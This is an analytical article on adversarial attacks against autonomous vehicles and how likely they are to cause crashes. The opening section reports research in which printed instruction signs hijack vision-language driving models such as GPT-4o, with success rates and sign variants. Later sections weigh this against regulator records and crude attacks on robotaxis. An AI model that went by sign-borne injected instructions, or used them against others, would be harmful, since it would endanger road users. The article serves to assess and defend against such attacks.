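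The attack had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL. InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the DriveLM images without any sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the reported error ranges overlap. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If they are right, later models would also have to learn which words to ignore, because better reading alone will not make them safer.

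The attacker may not need much skill. In DriveLM scenes where the attacker wanted the car to go, signs in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, compared with 84% for the optimised signs. A person could read the words and find them suspicious, but signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in some examples.

In the robotic-car test, a second small vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and took photographs from the car in different positions and light. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but recommended it anyway because of the sign. This suggests that the model still detected the danger, but the sign changed which evidence it acted on.

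However, the researchers removed the sign completely from the images without an attack, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of an extra object in the scene. A control sign with harmless text would have done that. The researchers also added the DriveLM signs digitally to recorded street images and calculated the success rates from decisions on single images. The only repeated closed-loop test involved a simulated drone, which landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs.

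Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because drivers have to obey temporary signs at roadworks and people directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues argue that a system should judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings. A simple version would let lidar or radar block an instruction to proceed when something solid is in the way. That would help with the parked robot, but not with a false instruction to turn into a clear road that the car should not enter.

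### Whether cars in service use such models

Burbano and colleagues did not test any production cars, and they used general-purpose models that were not specially trained for driving. They write that commercial autonomous vehicles allow the use of such models, but their source for this is the documentation of PX4, flight-control software for drones.

*Beyond Crash* states that modern driving systems increasingly include vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving decisions. It names Waymo, Baidu and Aurora as companies with vehicles in commercial service, but doesn't say which of them let such a model choose the car's actions. Tesla's description of its software as an end-to-end driving network doesn't show whether Tesla does so, since a network can turn images into steering without treating words as commands. A company might also use a language model to explain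 a scene or label training data while other software drives.

Driverless cars sometimes struggle with genuine instructions at roadworks, which is slight evidence that they may also be hard to command with false ones. Burbano and colleagues mention videos of autonomous vehicles struggling to follow people who direct traffic with signs, and cite a January 2025 report about a Waymo taxi confused by a construction worker's hand signals. But Waymo and its competitors have a strong commercial reason to fix this problem, and a car that follows improvised signs more readily will need a reliable way to reject fake ones.

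## From a wrong manoeuvre to a crash

A car that runs a stop sign, speeds, leaves its lane or brakes for no reason usually does not crash. A crash also requires someone or something in the way, too little time to avoid it, and the failure of the remaining safeguards. Cars make all four errors without any attacker, so official records give a rough idea of how often harm follows. Tesla's false braking produced about 25,900 reported incidents and no known crashes, while a lane-following error in 2018 killed a driver.

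### The chance that someone is in the way

Suppose a car runs a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and crosses a road where traffic also moves at 30 mph. Each lane is 3.7 m wide, and every car is 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide. The first car occupies a lane for $(3.7+4.7)/13.4 \approx 0.63$ seconds. A car on the other road needs $(4.7+1.9)/13.4 \approx 0.49$ seconds to pass through the strip that the first car is using. If nobody brakes or swerves, the two collide when the second car arrives within a window of about 1.1 seconds. With $q$ vehicles an hour arriving at random times, the chance of a collision is

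$$P = 1 - e^{-1.1\,q/3600}.$$

That is 0.6% on a road with 20 vehicles an hour, 6% with 200 and 17% with 600. Braking by either driver would lower these figures, and pedestrians or cyclists on the crossing would raise them.

### How fast and how reliably drivers take over

In a driver-assistance car, the driver is meant to catch the error. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take control, though averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or looking away from the road.

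Many of those drivers heard or felt an alarm prompting them to take over. A car that has misread a sign gives no such alarm, because its software has not detected a problem. US regulators say many Tesla drivers in accidents reported no warning before their cars behaved erratically (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

At a stop sign, a driver who gets no alarm has little time to notice that the car isn't braking. From 30 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², starts slowing about 26 m before the line. If it doesn't slow, the driver can still stop within 15 m by braking hard, at 6 m/s². The car covers the 11 m between those two points in less than 0.9 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake has about a third of the average takeover time. A driver who has read the sign and already has a foot over the brake pedal has a much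 better chance of stopping in time.

Even a driver who is watching the road may fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable driving system on a test track until it failed to react to an object in the lane. Twenty-one hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

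When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that, in certain circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The agency also counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

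A more recent crash may be an extreme example. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

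NHTSA is separately examining whether Full Self-Driving recognises when glare or dust has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver properly. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Reuters figures cited by Digital Trends. Because the system relies only on cameras, as NHTSA notes, such a warning would also be the driver's main protection if someone dazzled the cameras on purpose.

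This evidence all concerns drivers who had to notice that a car was failing to do something. Drivers do better when the car does something they can feel. In the false-braking complaints, they typically overrode the car by pressing the accelerator. Drivers who noticed the braking are more likely to have complained, but a sudden loss of speed is hard to miss, unlike an ignored stop sign, which the driver cannot feel.

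### Running stop signs and red lights

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. It is unclear whether the driver was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot. Basic Autopilot does not stop for stop signs, so if the driver was using it, the car's software may not have made an error. In either case, the driver did not stop the car, and another person was in its path.

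In October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. At the start, NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The two most common kinds of error were entering a junction on red and changing into an oncoming lane. For red lights, Center for Auto Safety's *2026 tesla model 3* reproduces the agency's count of 18 complaints and one media report. Carrier Management (2025) adds six reports of cars that entered on red and then crashed into other vehicles.

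If no incident appears twice, about a quarter of those red-light reports involved a crash. The chance that running a red light leads to a crash is probably much lower, because crashes are more likely to be recorded. US companies must report certain crashes that involve driving automation, but a car that runs a light and hits nobody enters the record only if someone complains or films it.

Complaints have since grown to 62, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 3 December 2025. Ott compares this with the original 58, but 14 of those were crash reports and media reports, so the comparable earlier figure is 44. Nobody has published how many red lights the same cars stopped for, so an error rate can't be calculated from the reports.

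It is also unclear how many of the errors began with perception. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it would assess both how accurately Full Self-Driving detects signals, signs and lane markings and how appropriately it responds to them. A car that detects a red light and drives through it has a different fault from one that an attacker has fooled, although people on the crossing road face the same danger.

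### Driverless cars at school buses

A driverless car has nobody on board to make up for an error, so it relies on its map, several kinds of sensor and its ability to detect crossing traffic and pedestrians. At an ordinary stop sign, the map should be the most useful of these. But a school bus has a stop sign on an arm that folds out wherever the bus stops, so no map can record its location.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how Waymo's cars came to pass school buses illegally. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The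 cars had detected the buses, so the error was in planning, not perception.

Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, but citations give only a minimum count of the times its cars passed school buses. According to an e-mail to Waymo from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, the Austin school district alone documented 19 passes and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses pick up and drop off children. In one of the 19, a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

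On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the software update had fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix as complete. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

In one of the later incidents, a human safeguard failed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The car was standing still, so the agent was not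 short of time, but the agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Waymo argued in its recall report that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions stayed fully functional while its cars passed the buses. The absence of collisions is consistent with this claim but does not establish it. Even 25 passes without a collision, the total from Austin and Atlanta, would be compatible at 95% confidence with a collision risk as high as 11% per pass.

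If a sticker hides a stop sign from a driverless car, the car can still detect cross traffic and brake for it. A laser that erases a pedestrian from the lidar data removes one of the ways the car could detect the person and brake. Hiding the pedestrian is therefore probably more dangerous than hiding the sign, if the attack also gets past the car's other sensors.

An autonomous car can avoid crossing traffic only if its sensors detect it in time. Later that January, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation but has not said that the car's perception system made an error. A car that has run a stop sign can also encounter someone coming out from behind a parked van or a hedge, with very little road left to brake.

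### Exceeding the limit

Speeding leaves less time to avoid someone in the car's path, though it does not put them there. In the Belgian tests of July 2026, Tesla's supervised system often displayed a limit of 50 km/h where the sign showed 30. Suppose a driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 18 m. From 50 km/h, it travels almost 21 m before the driver touches the brake, so it hits a child 18 m away at 50 km/h. If software reacts in half a second instead, the slower car stops in 10 m, and the faster one is still doing about 45 km/h after the same distance.

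Few recorded crashes are attributed to misread speed limits. Police would normally report such a crash as speeding and would have no reason to mention what limit the car had displayed. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast near schools. It lists about 1,000 vehicles, four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents come from social media, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, which makes them harder to get right from a map than ordinary limits.

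A supervising driver usually has many seconds to correct a wrong speed, which is longer than for a missed stop line. But there is less to prompt a correction, particularly if the surrounding traffic is also going too fast.

### Leaving the lane

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore, the triangle of road between the through lanes and an exit, where the painted lines were worn, because of limitations in the software that processed the camera images.

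Seconds before the crash, the car was following another vehicle when it began to move left. With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated the car from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered away. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's method of monitoring drivers was ineffective.

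Six seconds at that speed is about 180 m of road. By contrast, the dirty-road patch moved a simulated car to the edge of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average. An attentive driver could have prevented the Model X crash. The driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, when he had apparently corrected it in time.

Neither the forward-collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed these systems to detect the kind of crash cushion that protected the barrier. A crash 11 days earlier had crushed the cushion, and the impact was much worse because the highway authority had not yet repaired it.

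Chance is less likely to prevent a crash after a lane error than after a missed stop sign. A car that misses a stop sign may cross an empty road, but a barrier beside the lane is always there, as is oncoming traffic on a busy two-lane road. The time available to correct a lane error depends on how sharply the car turns and how much space lies beyond the line. On a highway with a wide, empty shoulder, a car can drift a metre or two out of its lane and come back without touching anything.

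### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes without cause endangers mainly the vehicle behind it. Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$, and the follower keeps a time gap of $h$ seconds, which is a distance of $vh$. The leader brakes to a stop at rate $a$ and travels $v^2/2a$. The follower reacts after $r$ seconds, then brakes equally hard, and so travels $vr + v^2/2a$. The follower stops in time only if

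$$vh + \frac{v^2}{2a} > vr + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h > r.$$

If both cars brake to a stop at the same rate, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front, whatever the braking rate or initial speed. At 65 mph and 6 m/s², the impact comes about four seconds after the leader starts braking, with the follower moving 20 mph faster.

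The result assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard. A heavier follower that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs another 14 m at 65 mph, or about half a second more headway. Automatic emergency braking in the following car helps by reducing $r$.

Most false braking does not bring a car to a halt, however. If the leader loses only $\Delta v$ of its speed and the follower copies the same braking $r$ seconds later, the gap shrinks by $r\,\Delta v$. They collide when

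$$h < r\,\frac{\Delta v}{v}.$$

If the leader stops completely, $\Delta v = v$ and the condition is the same as before. If the leader slows from 65 mph to 45 mph, a follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds avoids hitting it as long as the time gap is more than 0.46 seconds, and few people drive that close.

This explains much of the record of Tesla's "phantom braking". Complaints to NHTSA about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars began to climb in late 2021, soon after Tesla dropped radar and switched to cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 with 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022) and had 758 by early May (NHTSA, 2022). Publicity accounts for some of the increase, since complaints rose around news reports and the opening of the investigation.

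NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then, the agency had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's reports brought the total to about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many drivers described sunny days and shadows on the road. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and the agency identified no collisions.

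Tesla issued updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it had found the hazard to be low, but said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

Harder braking has a worse safety record. When NHTSA opened a similar investigation of Honda's automatic emergency braking in February 2022, it had received 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Emergency braking can be much stronger than the slowing in the Tesla reports, and it gives drivers behind less warning.

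Phantom tests have caused both slowdowns and full stops. The projected pedestrian slowed a Model X from 18 to 14 mph, and a driver following with a 1.5-second reaction time would have lost less than 3 m of gap. The stop sign in an advertisement brought a Tesla to a standstill, so any driver following at a time gap shorter than their reaction time would have hit the car.

### When someone chooses the place

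Accidental errors occur wherever worn paint, a shadow or a software fault causes them, and in most of those places nobody is in the way. An attacker can choose the place and time. In the junction example, moving from a road with 20 vehicles an hour to one with 600 raises the chance of a collision almost thirtyfold, even though the car makes the same error. A junction with poor sightlines would also give the other driver much less chance to brake.

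An attack left at the roadside can also affect every susceptible car that passes. Accidental errors sometimes recur too. In Mountain View, the same car steered towards the barrier more than once, and the school-bus fault affected all 3,067 recalled Waymo vehicles. But engineers can find a fault like that in their own data and correct it across the fleet within weeks, as Waymo tried to do. An altered sign affects cars at only one location, so fleet-wide complaints could fall without revealing it.

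Some differences between attacks and natural conditions reduce the risk to people on the road. Many attacks work best in clear daylight, when the driver can still read the real sign and other road users can see the car coming, whereas glare and darkness can cause errors by both a car and its driver at the same moment. A busy junction also has more witnesses, including drivers who might report a strange sign.

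None of the roughly 25,900 false-braking reports involved a crash, so the true rate is probably below one crash per 8,600 reported incidents, assuming crashes were no less likely to be reported to NHTSA than other incidents. This limit covers only moderate braking at places no attacker chose, often with a driver who pressed the accelerator within seconds, so it doesn't apply to a full stop in dense traffic.

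## Hostile acts on real roads and easier ways to cause harm

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a physical adversarial attack caused a crash on a public road or that anyone used one to try to cause harm. People have attacked driverless cars in cruder ways, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, smashing their windscreens and setting them on fire.

### Why an attack could go unrecognised

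The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures and harm involving AI systems, includes a report on altered street signs. It is IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about the RP2 stickers, which researchers tested on their own classifiers. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes the newer attack, which uses printed instructions, as not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles.

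The closest thing to a real attack seems to be a 2024 prank in Los Angeles, in which an Instagram influencer stood at the roadside in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign to trick Waymo's taxis. The Hungarian motoring site Vezess reported it in *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024) and concluded from the video that the cars were not ready for false signs. That may be right, but a driverless car should be careful around a person at the kerb whatever the shirt shows, so a fair test would have included a plain shirt. Vezess also suggested that a shirt with a 90 km/h limit could make a car speed up in a 30 km/h zone near a school. This is much less likely if the car has a map. Stopping for an unexpected stop sign usually does little harm, and school buses carry movable ones, but there is no similar reason for a car to accept a limit three times as high as the one on its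 map.

The lack of a confirmed case doesn't mean that no attack has happened. Suppose people have carried out $N$ attacks, and each had an independent chance $r$ of somebody recognising and reporting it. The chance of no reports at all is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-r)^N.$$

This falls below 5% only after 29 attacks if $r$ is 10%, and after about 300 if $r$ is 1%. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that successful attacks are not common, but it can't rule out a few.

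$r$ may well be low for privately owned cars. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker behaves just like one that misses it because of glare. To tell the two apart, someone would have to examine the sign, recover the camera images and run the same software on an unaltered sign. Few people would do that after a near miss, and after a crash in a driver-assistance car, the police can blame the driver without investigating the sign.

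Driverless taxis keep better records of hostile acts. When San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalising Waymo cars 17 times in June 2024, they said cameras in the vehicles had captured every incident, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin*. The cameras would also record a strange sign, and engineers investigating an unexplained missed stop would probably find it in the footage.

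The public might not hear about such an attack. After men attacked a Waymo car with a passenger inside in May 2026, the company refused to give him the video, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. Police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In Denver, Waymo allowed its investigators to report only seven of about 30 attacks on its cars to the police, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Those attacks could be recognised without analysing a neural network, so subtle ones could be reported even less often.

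### What people have done to driverless cars

In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. According to Mission Local, the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. KQED describes one car flashing its orange side lights and staying where it was. The group complained that driverless cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and it launched its "Week of Cone" shortly before a hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. Fortune (2023) quotes the group's instructions to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty. Anyone who followed them would have stopped the car without damaging it.

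In February 2024, someone set fire to a Waymo taxi in San Francisco's Chinatown, and police arrested a 14-year-old. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people spray-painted Waymo cars and set some on fire (SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked*, 2026). In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man over attacks on several cars. They alleged that he put a cone on one car's sensors, damaged another's roof sensor and stamped on a third until its windscreen caved in, with a passenger inside (CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*).

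Several attackers have exploited the cars' caution around people. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The car drove off after about six minutes, when the man had moved far enough away.

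The attack in May was similar. At about 3:30 in the morning, a man grabbed the front bumper of a Waymo, stopping it, and then he and a second man took turns hitting the windscreen, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. The passenger was trapped for about ten minutes. In July, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood and tore parts out of it. Drivers had to brake to avoid the stationary car, and traffic on Sunset Boulevard stopped until police arrested him (International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*).

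The Denver attacks began when Waymo opened its service there in September 2026. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* and Attack of the Fanboy describe a man who blocked the cars with his own, put cones around some of them and threw eggs. At least one car had a passenger. Cleaning had cost about $2,000 by late November. The district attorney's office at first saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage, then began collecting evidence of possible damage.

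None of these accounts mentions a physical injury, although the passenger in the May attack thought he was going to die. The acts caused stops, damage and blocked traffic, but no reported collisions. Attack of the Fanboy also mentions people who reportedly tried to run Waymo cars off the road, which could easily cause a collision, but it gives no details.

Most of these attacks did not require the cars to misperceive anything. The cone on the bonnet and the man holding the bumper were both real. Waymo could make its cars harder to trap by letting them push past people, but then they would eventually hit someone. As long as the cars stop for people, an attacker can stop one by standing in front of it and has little need to project an image of a pedestrian.

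A case in Atlanta in 2026 came closer to a sign attack. Up to 50 empty Waymo cars had driven into a dead-end street in a single hour, so residents put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep them out. Eight cars got stuck trying to turn around (Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*). It is unclear whether the cars treated the toy as a road sign or as an obstacle. Either way, the residents disrupted the cars without using a pattern designed to fool a detector.

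### The argument for removing the sign

Justin Gilmer and four colleagues had made the general argument in 2018, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They mainly criticised papers on defending against tiny changes to images, which often cited the stop-sign attack as a reason to worry. They asked what someone who wanted self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction would actually do.

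An attacker has no reason to limit themselves to a few faint marks. They could cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and Gilmer and colleagues put its success rate at 100%. It also takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas designing an adversarial pattern takes expertise and the pattern may not work on the model the car actually uses.

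They also pointed out that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they should have. Even without attacks, therefore, designers have to make cars that can cope with a missing stop sign. A car that does this well should also cope with a hidden one.

The 100% figure may not hold for a car with a map that records the sign, since the car may stop even if the sign is gone. But the same map would also defeat a sticker. A hiding attack can at most keep the camera from detecting the sign, and removing the sign does the same. For any given car, removal should therefore work at least as well as the best possible sticker, unless a bare post or a covered sign makes the car more cautious.

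This reasoning doesn't apply to appearing attacks or misread speed limits, since removing a sign cannot create a false one. But these attacks also have easy substitutes, such as putting up a realistic copy of a speed-limit sign or leaving a real obstacle in the road instead of projecting one. Six years before the prank in Los Angeles, Gilmer and colleagues noted that many shops already sold T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them.

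### The missing stop sign near Tampa

A missing stop sign can also kill people in ordinary cars. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a lorry hit a Camaro at a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, near Tampa, and killed the three 18-year-olds inside. The Camaro's driver should have faced a stop sign, which investigators found lying on the ground nearby.

In *Miller v. State* (2001), a Florida District Court of Appeal reviewed the case against three young people accused of taking the sign down. All three admitted stealing other signs within five miles of the junction but denied touching this one. Prosecutors showed the jury 21 recovered signs and argued that the three had started to steal this one and then abandoned it. The jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997.

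The evidence linking the defendants to the sign was purely circumstantial. Much depended on a friend who said "I believe" they had told him they took the other signs the day before the crash. The prosecutor told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". In February 2001, the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the manslaughter convictions because of this error and another in the prosecutor's closing argument. It called the case "extremely close", and repeated the phrase in a co-defendant's appeal, *Cole v. State* (2001). One of the three judges thought the evidence was too weak to have gone to a jury.

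Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges that May, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. The friend had already said that he lied in his testimony about the date. One motorist had testified that he saw a lorry reversing towards the sign the day before the crash and that the sign was on the ground when he came back after lunch. Other witnesses later said it had been down for days. Nobody has established who or what knocked it over.

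The case is often a useful example of how dangerous a missing sign can be, but no one proved that anybody removed the sign, let alone as a deliberate attack. Even the prosecutors did not claim that the defendants wanted anyone to crash. The case also shows how hard it is to trace a physical change at the roadside to a person, even after three deaths and a full trial.

Other attacks on human drivers are more direct. A laser pointer can dazzle a driver, and a heavy stone dropped from a bridge can kill someone in any car below, even if neither the driver nor the software makes an error. Hiding a pedestrian from a moving lidar took far more elaborate equipment, and the car would still have had to hit the pedestrian to cause harm.

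### When an attacker might prefer an altered sign

Gilmer and colleagues conceded that a less noticeable attack could be easier to deny and take longer to discover. An altered sign might also leave human drivers unaffected, which matters to an attacker who wants only automated cars to fail.

McAfee's tape, which many people overlooked, is the best evidence that a change can escape notice. But that tape fooled one old camera, and McAfee described the stickers it had started with as "easily noticeable". The stop-sign patterns that worked best in other tests were mostly conspicuous, and making them fainter made them less effective. Drivers may still take a conspicuous pattern for graffiti and leave it alone. A missing sign can also escape notice, since a driver new to the junction doesn't know one should be there. If the later witnesses near Tampa were right, people drove past the fallen sign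 for days and nobody put it back up.

An attack that affects only one make of car could appeal to someone who wants to discredit its manufacturer. In the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, only one of the four cars was vulnerable, but the researchers did not choose which one. An attacker with a particular make in mind would probably need a car of that make to practise on, and its next software update could stop the pattern from working. Driverless taxis are easy to single out without a pattern, because anyone can recognise a Waymo and put a cone on it.

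Some attacks leave more evidence than others. A sign projected from a drone, as in *MobilBye* (2019), would leave nothing at the roadside. A car that recorded video would still have an image of it, although the owner of a private car might never check. A sticker stays on the sign until somebody removes it. A sign on the ground may be the easiest to explain away, since wind or a reversing lorry could have knocked it over. The Tampa case suggests that an attacker can plausibly deny responsibility without using a subtle pattern.

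The remaining advantage is repetition. Once someone has a pattern that works, they can print many copies, and each could affect susceptible cars for as long as it stays up. Suppose a missing sign stays down for $T_m$ days and an altered one stays up for $T_a$ days. Let $m$ be the share of passing cars that rely on the targeted system to respond to the sign, and $s$ the chance that the alteration fools one of them. With the same traffic, the altered sign affects more vehicles than the missing one only if

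$$\frac{T_a}{T_m} > \frac{1}{m\,s}.$$

If 2% of cars rely on the system and the pattern fools half of them, an altered sign has to last 100 times as long as a missing sign to affect as many cars. If the authorities take a day to replace a missing sign, the altered one has to last more than three months. Stickers that look like graffiti might well last that long on a quiet road. The comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of removing a sign, because it counts every driver who reaches the unsigned junction, and many of them would slow down anyway.

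Crude methods are also easy to repeat. The three defendants near Tampa said they had taken all their signs in one evening. Safe Street Rebel spread its method with a short video, and anyone who watched it needed only a cone to copy it. A printed pattern would be harder to pass on, since it might work on only one version of one manufacturer's software.

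## Estimating the crash risk

An attack causes a crash only if several things happen in a row, so the crash rate it adds is a product:

$$R = e \times f \times w \times u \times c.$$

$R$ is the number of attack-related crashes per mile, and $e$ is the number of altered scenes a car meets per mile. The other terms are chances:

- $f$: the attack fools the car's perception.
- $w$: the fooled car then acts wrongly, instead of relying on a map or the traffic ahead.
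- $u$: no driver or emergency system corrects the error in time.
- $c$: the uncorrected error ends in a crash.

Each probability applies only to the cases that reach that step, so multiplying averages taken over all cases can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a car's errors happen at busy junctions, where drivers fail to correct 10% of them and 17% of the uncorrected ones end in a crash. The other half happen at quiet junctions, where the figures are 50% and 0.6%. The true chance of a crash per error is 1%, but multiplying the averages across the two junction types (30% and 8.8%) gives 2.6%.

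### A worked example

Take a hiding attack on stop signs, and a driver-assistance car that normally stops for them by itself.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$, encounters per mile | $3\times10^{-10}$ | $9\times10^{-8}$ | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | Assumptions |
| $f$, car fooled | 1% | 10% | 50% | Rough estimates from the car-park test and sales figures |
| $w$, car acts wrongly | 10% | 50% | 100% | High: simulated drives; others: assumptions |
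| $u$, nobody corrects it | 5% | 28% | 90% | Middle: test-track study; others: assumptions |
| $c$, crash follows | 0.6% | 6% | 17% | Calculated for 20, 200 and 600 vehicles an hour |
| Crashes per 100 million miles | $9\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0076 | 21 | Product |

The encounter rates are easier to judge as numbers of altered signs. If Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and 1,000 cars a day pass each altered sign, the low rate corresponds to one sign in the country, up for one day a year. The middle rate corresponds to ten signs up for 30 days each, and the high rate to 100 signs up for 90 days each.

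The high value of $w$ comes from the 2023 simulations, in which SysAdv made the car miss every stop in three settings. The middle value of $u$ is the share of drivers, 21 of 76, who hit the object in the 2018 test-track study. A stop sign gives a driver different cues than the object did, so this share is only a rough guide. The values of $c$ are somewhat too high because they don't account for braking by traffic on the other road.

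The encounter rate, $e$, is the largest source of uncertainty. Its high value is 9,000 times its low one, compared with 50 times for $f$ and less than 30 for each of the others. With everything else at its middle value, changing $e$ alone moves the result from 0.000025 to 0.23 crashes per 100 million miles, while changing $f$ alone moves it from 0.0008 to 0.04. Laboratory tests can narrow the ranges for $f$ and $w$, but not for $e$.

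The values in the high column probably can't all be right. If such cars drove 2% of all US miles, those values would imply almost 14,000 crashes a year, which investigators could hardly have missed. The middle column would imply about five crashes a year.

With the middle values, the risk is much higher at the junction itself. Once a car has met the altered sign, $e$ drops out of the calculation, and the chance of a crash is $0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.28 \times 0.06$, or about one in 1,200. If the sign stays up for 30 days and 2% of the 1,000 cars a day rely on the system, 600 such cars pass it. The expected number of crashes is then 0.5, which gives a 40% chance of at least one. On these figures, the national risk is tiny because attacks are rare, even though each attack is quite dangerous.

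### Why 6.67% is not the chance of fooling a random car

When Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks on production cars, 6.67% of combinations worked. That figure is not a good estimate of $f$ because it averages over six designs, two kinds of sign and four cars, whereas an attacker uses one design on one sign.

Both designs that worked were effective against the stop-sign function of one car model. If an attacker already has one of these designs, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the approaching car is that model.

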